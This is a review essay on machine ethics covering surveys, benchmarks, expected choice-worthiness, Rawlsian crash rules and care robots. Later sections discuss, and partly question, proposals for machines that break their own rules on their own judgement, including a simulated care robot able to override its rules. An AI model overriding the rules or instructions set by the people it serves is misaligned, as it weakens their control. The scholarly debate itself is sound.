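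Nallur replies that engineers need benchmarks or some other objective way to evaluate their work, and that they will keep using dilemmas because nobody has proposed an alternative. This explains the practice, but a lack of alternatives does not justify using a bad measure. His own survey also contains alternatives. Dennis's team checked its planner mathematically, and Nallur himself writes that nothing can replace "expensive and careful experimentation" on a robot.

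Bjørgen and colleagues, whom Nallur cites, have a better defence. They consider the dilemmas of moral philosophy less useful as benchmarks and prefer two other kinds. Common-sense dilemmas, in which they include cake or death, are easy for people but not for machines. These have a clear right answer, so they can at least reveal a machine that lacks basic competence. Machine ethics dilemmas arise only when a machine decides. For example, a lorry that takes control from its driver when people are in its path could prevent a terrorist attack, but hijackers could then stop it by standing in the road.

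### Ten systems compared

Nallur compares the systems on seven points to make up for the lack of accepted test cases. He includes user studies because ethical problems show up when a system works among real people, and simulations because they are a cheaper first check. He includes continuous learning because social norms change over time and differ between communities, and open code because outsiders need to verify developers' claims. Two other points, how a system represents actions and how it represents ethics, require descriptions. The table gives his entries for the remaining five.

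| System | User study | Simulation | Agents considered | Keeps learning | Open code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersons' eldercare robot | Yes | Yes | Several, in turn | No | Yes |
| Vanderelst and Winfield's Asimov robot | No | Yes | One | No | Yes, but no link |
| Berreby | No | Yes | Several | No | Yes |
| Serramia | No | No | Several | No | No |
| Shim and Arkin | Yes | No | Several, in turn | No | No |
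| Lindner (HERA) | Yes | Yes | One | No | Yes |
| Dennis | No | No | Several | No | No |
| Cointe | No | No | Several | No | Yes, but no link |
| Abel | No | Yes | One | No | Yes |
| Armstrong | No | No | One | Yes | No |

Three of the ten systems had user studies, five had simulations, and four had neither. Armstrong's is the only one that keeps learning, but it has not been built. Nallur lists six as openly available, but an appendix to the preprint of his survey has links for only four, and he could not find the code for the other two.

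His categories also leave out some of the evidence. The table has no column for mathematical proof, so Dennis's system appears untested, and no column for experiments with physical robots, which Vanderelst and Winfield carried out. In the text, Nallur calls the ethics of Shim and Arkin's robot for patients with Parkinson's disease deontological, but in the table he writes that it implements no particular theory. The table's description is better because the robot follows a few rules from medical guidelines, and such rules need not rest on any theory of duty.

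Nallur concludes that no system so far is "satisfactorily robust" across different situations or free of its designer's bias. The claim about robustness is fair if it means that nobody has demonstrated such robustness. Four of the ten systems had neither user studies nor simulations, so it can't mean that all ten were tried in many situations and failed. No machine could be free of its designer's bias, because somebody always has to choose the rules, the training cases or the rewards. It is more useful to ask whether other people can find and correct the designer's choices, and Nallur's points about open code and learning are relevant to that question.

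### Newer tests

In 2022, Rajitha Ramanayake and Nallur proposed a small set of ethical challenges for elder-care robots, which they called "whetstones". They had found no evidence of ethical reasoning in commercial products and assumed this was because there were no agreed standards. Their paper sorts the robots into categories and offers challenges for them, an approach similar to the domain-specific ethics Nallur had called for in 2020. The challenges describe conflicts between values, but not in a form that a computer can use directly.

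A year later, Louise Dennis wrote in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, a paper with Nallur and other colleagues, that the understanding of ethical benchmarking was "in its infancy" and rested on small ad hoc collections of examples. In their 2026 workshop paper *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan still find no agreed standard, and they know of no machine ethics test set used outside the team that made it.

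Researchers have built many more tests for language models. Dennis and colleagues review seven from 2024 and 2025, which differ a good deal in what they measure:

- MoralBench has a model agree or disagree with moral statements, or choose the more acceptable of two, and scores it against the answers of human populations.
- The Greatest Good Benchmark measures utilitarian leanings. Many models strongly favour helping everyone impartially but reject harming some people to help others, a combination that fits neither the general public nor the standard philosophical positions.
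- Morables has models pick the moral of 709 fables and short stories. Even strong models sometimes reject their own earlier answers when the question is framed differently. Many of the fables are probably in the training data, so a correct answer may come from memory.
- DailyDilemmas contains 1,360 everyday conflicts with two possible actions each and no official right answer. It reveals which values a model puts first, and its developers found that instructions to the model had only a limited effect on these priorities.

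Most of these tests measure what a model judges to be right, which can differ from what it does. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to make pornographic images of a former partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement if it recognises that this is wrong, but it makes a moral choice only when it refuses. They add that developers keep updating models, so a score may be out of date by the time someone relies on it. They recommend recording the exact version and settings and repeating the test later.

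*MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark that uses "morality chains", or ranked lists of norms, to test agents that act over a series of steps. In the surgeon's case, avoiding intentional killing could rank above saving many lives, so a program that only counts lives would fail. This is an improvement on a single trolley problem, but whoever writes the chain still decides the right answer.

For many uses, a test of basic moral competence may be better than a dilemma. Dennis and colleagues note that this competence is mostly what people want when they consider putting machines into everyday life. A household robot should interrupt its work to stop a child from falling down the stairs, and a medical system should put the patient ahead of its designer's sponsors. Almost everyone agrees on these answers, so they are easier to score than the trolley problem, and the hard part for the robot is noticing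 the child in time.

### Changing the theory with the context

Nallur's own remedy for the lack of robustness is to let a machine draw on several ethical theories. The same machine should handle different contexts "by simply updating credence in theories", while staying consistent within each context. He also wants it to be able to explain its decisions. For the method of decision he points to the philosopher William MacAskill, who holds that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should maximise expected choice-worthiness. Choice-worthiness is the score a theory gives to an act, and the expected value is a weighted sum:

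expected choice-worthiness of an act = Σ (credence in theory *i* × score from theory *i*)

For the robot that can lie to get a patient to exercise, suppose consequentialism gives the lie 3 points and the truth −1, while deontology gives the lie −10 and the truth 0. The designers set the robot's credence in consequentialism at 0.6 in a hospital and 0.8 in a gym, with the rest going to deontology.

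| Act | Consequentialism | Deontology | Hospital (0.6 and 0.4) | Gym (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 3 | −10 | −2.2 | 0.4 |
| Tell the truth | −1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The robot tells the truth in the hospital and lies in the gym. It switches to lying when its credence in consequentialism passes about 0.71. But this threshold depends on the units. If deontology assigns the lie −100 instead of −10, the robot will not lie until its credence in consequentialism passes 0.96. A theory that assigns very large values can thus dominate the decision even when the robot has low credence in it, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

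*Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016), the MacAskill paper that Nallur cites, supports the formula only in part. It covers cases where the formula can't be used, because a theory only ranks the options or because its scores can't be compared with another theory's. MacAskill treats the theories as voters. An option gains a point from a theory for each option the theory ranks below it and loses a point for each one ranked above it, and each theory's points are weighted by its credence. When there are only two options, the one favored by theories with more than half of the credence always wins. In the hospital case, this method would make the robot lie, whereas the formula makes it tell the truth. A designer who follows Nallur's advice has to choose between the two methods, but Nallur doesn't mention that they can give different results.

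Changing credences with the context is also odd, because moving a robot from a hospital to a gym is no evidence that consequentialism is true. Nallur would answer that different theories may be correct in different situations. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give a formula that can allow for this. It adds up the scores over every combination of context and theory, weighted by the probability of each combination, so a theory can have a high credence in one context and a low one in another. But someone must still supply all these numbers, which brings back the designer bias Nallur wanted to avoid.

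In the 2023 position paper, Nallur proposes that when principles conflict, the machine should use the one its immediate stakeholders prefer, which would avoid relying on the designer. His example is a robot with a video camera that lets family or carers visit an elderly person remotely. The carers need to see the patient, but the patient expects privacy in the bedroom. If they disagree about the camera, the robot needs a further rule about whose preference counts.

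Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's views in this way only moves the moral decision elsewhere, because somebody has to decide whose views count, how to record them and how to combine them. The same difficulty arises when a machine combines moral considerations, as they show with a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. In their simplified scoring, leaving the post up has two considerations in its favour and one against, while removing it has one in favour and one against. If an option needs two considerations in its favour, leaving the post up is the only permissible option, but if a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither is permissible.

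They also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some matters should be left to the individual, whatever the group prefers. In Nallur's example, this would let the patient decide about the bedroom camera, even if every carer and relative wanted it on.

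## Bauer's reply and later attempts to build what it proposed

Whose preferences a robot should follow is partly a political question, and Bauer thinks the survey neglects politics. He separates small-scale interactions between a few people and machines from systems that affect a whole society. A care robot deciding what to do about one resident is a small-scale case, while an automated trading system is large-scale because it is tied into the wider economy. Nallur deals almost entirely with the small scale. For the large scale, Bauer points to work such as "society-in-the-loop", which is modelled on the idea of keeping a human in the loop. He also cites "social-systems analysis", Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's proposal to think through an AI system's possible effects on every party.

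Bauer's criticism of the survey is accurate but mild, because Nallur set out to review machines, and the work Bauer lists is about how people should study and govern them. Bauer also grants that the two scales may not be entirely separable. Serramia's method, which selects compatible norms for a whole care home, already falls between them.

Bauer also doubts that Nallur can separate ethical theories from the techniques for implementing them, since some theories suit some techniques best. For example, a utilitarian machine needs numbers it can add, and a machine that acquires virtues needs a way to learn. But a technique rarely determines which theory a machine follows. HERA can apply several ethical principles to the same causal graph, and Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into a malicious one by changing a sign in its code.

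Bauer agrees with Nallur that no system is robust enough, and suggests that machines need both general and domain-specific principles. A robot that works in a clinic and then accompanies a patient home might need special rules about medical records in the clinic and a general rule against deception everywhere. It would also need a way to decide what to do when these rules conflict, for instance if a relative asks about something in the records. Bauer bases his answer on two-level utilitarianism, one of the theories he adds to the survey.

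### Are Asimov's laws duties?

Nallur gives Asimov's three laws as an example of a consequentialist framework. Bauer replies that they are duties, and that nothing in them resembles a demand to maximise happiness or welfare. The wording of the laws supports Bauer, but the robot Vanderelst and Winfield built to follow them fits Nallur's description, because its consequence engine predicts where everyone will end up and scores the result.

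The two readings give different results when the robot can save two people only by harming a third. Suppose two people will each break a leg by walking into a hole, and the robot can reach them in time only by knocking over a bystander, who will also break a leg. If each injury carries a penalty of 100, the total is 100 if the robot acts and 200 if it stands still, so a machine that minimizes the total penalty will knock the bystander over. Most deontologists hold that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to rescue, and would tell the robot to stand still.

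The first law doesn't settle the case, because it forbids both injury and inaction, and here the robot must choose one of them. The law treats the two as equivalent, but the distinction between them matters a great deal to deontologists, so the law is less clearly deontological than Bauer suggests. The real robot could not make this distinction because its safety score didn't record who had caused the harm, so Nallur's label fits the machine, although Bauer's fits the text of the laws.

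### Virtue learned from examples

The survey has no machine based on virtue ethics, and Bauer fills this gap with a model that Don Howard and Ioan Muntean published in 2016 and 2017. Their agent learns from moral examples, much as people do in Aristotle's account, and becomes increasingly disposed to behave well. It uses machine learning to find patterns of virtuous behaviour in the examples. It can also have rules, but these play a minor role. Howard and Muntean aim to simulate human virtue, not to reproduce the inner experience of making a moral decision.

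Their agent acquires its dispositions by learning the "folk morality" of a community, so it would learn the community's prejudices along with its kindness. Nallur's wish for machines that reflect the society around them has the same weakness. People rely on a virtuous person partly because that person is consistent, but a neural network trained on the behaviour of care workers may act inconsistently, even in situations it met during training, according to *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024).

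Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, built virtuous agents in software and described them in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022). In his simulation, the agents learned from experience to cooperate where selfish behaviour would have left everyone worse off. Stenseke combined this bottom-up development of dispositions with a top-down definition of flourishing that he chose himself.

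### Rules first or calculation first

Two-level utilitarianism comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare. At the first level, people follow everyday rules, such as keeping promises, because these generally promote happiness. At the second level, they work out directly which act would produce the most happiness in dilemmas that the rules don't cover.

Bauer had proposed a machine of this kind in 2018. It checks its rules first, and if they don't determine what to do, a utility calculator finds the best act, provided there is enough time and information. The machine can then add a new rule for similar cases. Lucas and Comstock's 2015 proposal reverses the order, so that the machine calculates first and falls back on rules when time runs out. They also replace the goal of the greatest possible happiness with a lower one, which is to make some people happier without making anyone unhappy.

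Suppose a care robot has a rule to wake a resident at eight for her medicine. One morning she has slept badly, and the medicine would work just as well at nine. Lucas and Comstock's robot would let her sleep, since she gains and nobody loses, unless it could not finish the calculation by eight. Bauer's robot would follow the rule and wake her. If the power went out and it had no rule for that, it would calculate that it should light her way to the bathroom, and would remember this for the next power cut.

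Bauer's order makes the robot faster and easier to predict, but it can leave a bad rule in place, because the robot calculates only when its rules don't settle what to do. The order also fits poorly with his own account of the theory. He says that on one plausible interpretation the rules exist to save time, and that an unbiased person with enough time and complete information should calculate. On that view, a robot with all night to think about the eight o'clock rule should calculate too.

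Brad Hooker, a philosopher who defends rule utilitarianism, objects to adding a calculator to the rules at all. He argues that people will lose confidence in the rules if a calculator is used whenever they conflict. Bauer thinks people could gain confidence, because the calculator settles conflicts definitively. Hooker's argument is stronger where people rely on a rule as a promise. A patient who learns that the robot tells the truth unless a calculation favours lying has little reason to believe it. The objection is more damaging to Lucas and Comstock, whose robot calculates whenever it has time, than to Bauer, whose robot calculates only when its rules give no answer.

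Bauer also argues that a rules-first machine can have something like virtue, because a virtue can be written as a rule of the form "given stimulus S, in conditions C, take action A", and a robust set of such rules could amount to character. But this formula omits the reason for acting, so it also describes a thermostat.

### Agent, deed and consequence

Two-level utilitarianism ultimately judges actions by happiness. Bauer turns to the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine published in 2014, for a theory in which no single moral tradition is decisive. According to the model, people judge a situation by the character and intentions of the person acting, the act itself, and the outcome, which correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. Dubljević (2020), in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes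 the model for self-driving cars. A good intention and a good result can partly make up for breaking a law, as when a driver speeds to get an injured passenger to hospital.

Unlike a count of lives, the model accounts for malice. In an example of Dubljević's, reported by his university, NC State, five terrorists in a car exploit another vehicle's programming to get a pedestrian killed. A vehicle that only counts lives would protect the terrorists. The model would be hard to implement in this case, because a car cannot reliably tell terrorists from commuters in the second before a crash.

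Two studies have since tested whether people judge everyday driving as the model predicts. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, gave short stories to 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up. The child then arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. All three of the model's components affected how acceptable the philosophers found the driver's conduct. Obeying traffic rules had the largest effect, 2.73 points on a scale from 1 to 10. But the other story, about driving a cat to the vet, fitted the model so poorly that the team repeated its tests without it.

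Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, presented slightly adapted versions of both stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories as text, and the others watched computer-generated clips. In a second experiment, 146 students watched clips of five stories in a room with a 360-degree screen. The table gives the difference each component made, in points on the same scale. The students' figures are based on what they personally found acceptable.

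| Participants | Good rather than bad driver | Rule kept rather than broken | Good rather than bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists, text | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
| Ethicists, video | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| Students, 360-degree video | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Only the driver's character had a consistent effect. Ethicists who read the stories preferred drivers who broke the rules, which is the opposite of the 2025 result with similar people and texts. The team has no compelling explanation for this. The effect of character may be inflated because the bad drivers were a child abuser and a man who was violent to a dog, and few people would rate such drivers highly even if they stopped at a stop sign.

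Pflanzer and colleagues suggest programming a car with a value from 0 to 1 for each component and a weight for how much each one counts. The later results make it hard to choose the weights, since outcomes mattered most to ethicists who read the stories and hardly at all to those who watched them. The drivers were also all human, and participants knew how each journey had ended, whereas a car must decide based on risk. In both studies, people who favoured different ethical theories gave broadly similar verdicts, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build a car that most people can accept, at least in ordinary traffic.

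### The worst-off person in a crash

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, draws on the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. He argued that they would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off do as well as possible, a rule known as maximin. Leben applies maximin to crashes, since someone behind the veil could be either the passenger or the pedestrian.

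The car first estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible action. It then compares the lowest chance under each action and picks the action where that chance is highest. If two actions tie, it compares their next-lowest chances. If all their chances tie, it chooses at random.

Suppose three people are at risk, and the car can take action A or action B:

| Action | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Expected survivors | Lowest chance |
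|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A utilitarian car picks A, which saves half a life more on average. Leben's car picks B, because the worst-off person has a 40% chance of survival instead of 10%. Bauer endorses Leben's claim that the best thing about this approach is its respect for persons as equals and its refusal to sacrifice one person's interests for others. But in this case, persons 2 and 3 each lose 40 percentage points so that person 1 can gain 30.

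The trade-off can be much worse, as in an example from Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about Leben's paper. A car must either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall. Braking gives each pedestrian a 5% chance of survival, and swerving gives the passenger a 1% chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99% chance. Leben's car brakes, because 5% is better than 1%. The expected number of survivors is then 1.19 out of five, compared with 3.97 if it swerves. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would swerve, so the four pedestrians' lives can depend on a difference that no sensor could measure reliably.

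The post also reports the objection that people might take fewer precautions because the rule favours whoever is most likely to die. Leben replies convincingly that such dilemmas are rare and that a seat belt is useful in every other accident. His reply to the complaint that the results are counterintuitive is weaker. He says that any moral rule produces counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently, which is true, but some rules produce worse ones than others.

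A more serious problem comes from the veil of ignorance itself. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the three people in the table has a 63% chance of surviving under A and 47% under B, so a self-interested person would seem to have good reason to choose A. Rawls had people behind the veil disregard such odds, partly because they could not know how likely they were to end up in any social position, but the odds in a crash with three people are easy to work out. Rawls also meant his principle for the basic institutions of society, not for single decisions. If everyone were equally likely to be in each position over many crashes, always choosing A would give even the worst-off better prospects. The case for B is stronger if the same kind of person, such as a cyclist, is always person 1.

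### Who has the authority to decide

Bauer takes his case for political theory from Johannes Himmelreich, who argued in 2020 that the ethics of technology needs more political philosophy. Himmelreich offers three concepts. Reasonable pluralism means people can justifiably disagree about complex questions because they have lived different lives. Autonomy means individual choice should sometimes count for more than values society set in advance. Legitimate authority concerns who makes the rules and how, which affects whether the public can accept them.

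One suggestion is to let users of self-driving cars set some of the driving parameters. This works for choosing between a gentle ride and a quick one, but not for choosing between Leben's rule and the utilitarian one, because pedestrians would bear the risk without having had a say. Himmelreich's concepts do not determine which rule a programmer should install, but they help explain why neither the programmer nor the passenger should make that choice alone.

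Bauer admits that he has not focused on testing. He thinks the dilemmas Nallur lists can be part of testing, and that another test will be whether machines fit successfully into society. He also welcomes Nallur's idea of letting machines with different ethics compete, but notes that people must first decide what counts as winning. The machine that saves the most lives may not be the one that respects rights most consistently.

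### Nallur's position in 2023

The 2023 position paper by Nallur and colleagues cites Bauer's 2018 proposal for a two-level machine, but not his reply to the survey. They see some promise in the proposal, because the machine could approximate a virtuous agent and its rules would make its decisions fast and easy to explain. They compare it with the psychological theory that people have one system for rapid decisions and another for reflection. But they want to go further and let a machine switch between several kinds of reasoning, so that its owners can replace an outdated method without rebuilding the rest of it.

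Switching would also let a machine break rules. Researchers who study organisations use the term "pro-social rule breaking" for deliberately breaking a rule to help someone, as a nurse might by letting a dying patient's family stay after visiting hours. Nallur admits that a machine able to ignore one kind of reasoning can ignore them all. He accepts this because it brings the machine closest to human decision-making, but that is a doubtful reason, since people want the machine to be more reliable than they are.

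His co-authors Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu take almost the opposite view. They would choose an ethical theory and an ethical code for the domain, express them in formal logic, and build them into the machine's operating system, so that each action follows from a proof that others can check. Nallur objects that more than one principle applies to any real ethical problem, so choosing a theory first leaves much of the difficulty unresolved. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that the main theories contradict each other and that they have no finished solution.

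Louise Dennis points out that correct reasoning can still start from a bad description. Suppose a smart home follows the principle of double effect, which forbids an action if any of its intended consequences is harmful. In a fire at night, the home should turn on the lights so that people can get out. But if a designer has listed the use of electricity as both a harm and part of what the home intends, the principle forbids turning them on. The four agree that most current applications should use formal methods, backed by testing, consultation and monitoring after release. They disagree about whether artificial moral agents already exist. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say they have a theorem that such agents exist, and the other two doubt the definitions behind it.

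Some of this disagreement is between disciplines. In *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines* (2022), Stenseke describes a philosophical and an engineering approach to machine ethics, which conflict because their aims and practices differ. Nallur's concern with evaluation and Bauer's concern with missing theories fit this description well.

### A robot that can break its rules

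Ramanayake and Nallur gave the ability to break rules to a simulated robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, which protects the resident's health but somewhat reduces their autonomy. It can record the missed dose without alerting anyone, which protects their autonomy but puts their health at some risk, or it can remind the resident again.

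The robot has two rules. It must not disobey the resident's instructions, and it must report to the care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. It also has a collection of cases in which a practitioner who had worked in elder care for more than ten years judged whether an action was acceptable and which value it served. For a new situation, the robot consults the three most similar cases.

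The robot's "character" consists of three settings: the weight it gives to the resident's autonomy, the weight it gives to their wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. The robot may break a rule only if the similar cases support doing so and the likely result fits these settings. For example, a smaller gain in autonomy can justify breaking a rule if the robot gives autonomy more weight. On the researchers' scale, recording a missed dose scores 0.5 for autonomy and reporting it scores −0.7.

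The researchers tried four characters in six cases, which differed in the importance of the medicine and in whether the resident had already missed two doses. When the medicine was insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker at the first opportunity. They did the same for blood pressure medicine after two missed doses. With a painkiller and no earlier missed doses, their behaviour differed:

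| Character | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Values autonomy, takes risks | Reminded the resident again, then recorded the missed dose |
| Moderate on all three settings | The same |
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | Kept reminding the resident |
| Values wellbeing, takes risks | Reminded the resident again, then alerted the care worker |

The third result is odd because a robot set to respect autonomy ended up nagging. It would not alert the care worker, and taking the risk of only recording the dose did not fit its character.

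Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 to 5. Their 48 ratings average about 4.1, and the only one below 3 went to a robot that kept repeating reminders about a painkiller. However, Ramanayake and Nallur had asked them to take into account the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. The ratings partly measure whether the robot acted in character, so a consistently callous robot could also score well. One ethicist explained that two of the robots set to favor autonomy should have overridden the practitioner's advice, because that would have been consistent with their settings.

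The researchers say the simulation is deliberately simple and not meant for real use. All its moral examples came from one person, which is a limited version of learning from virtuous people. The design does improve on Bauer's two-level machine in one respect, because the robot can set aside a rule that applies but gives a bad result. Bauer's machine starts calculating only when no rule applies.

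Ramanayake and Nallur expect each care home to choose the character that suits it. They present this as simpler than the existing methods, citing an estimate that a self-driving car would need nearly 200 rules, drawn up with a nationwide public consultation, to suit a particular region. Adjusting three settings certainly takes less work, but a consultation gives the people affected a say. Here the care home could decide how much a resident's autonomy counts without asking the resident.
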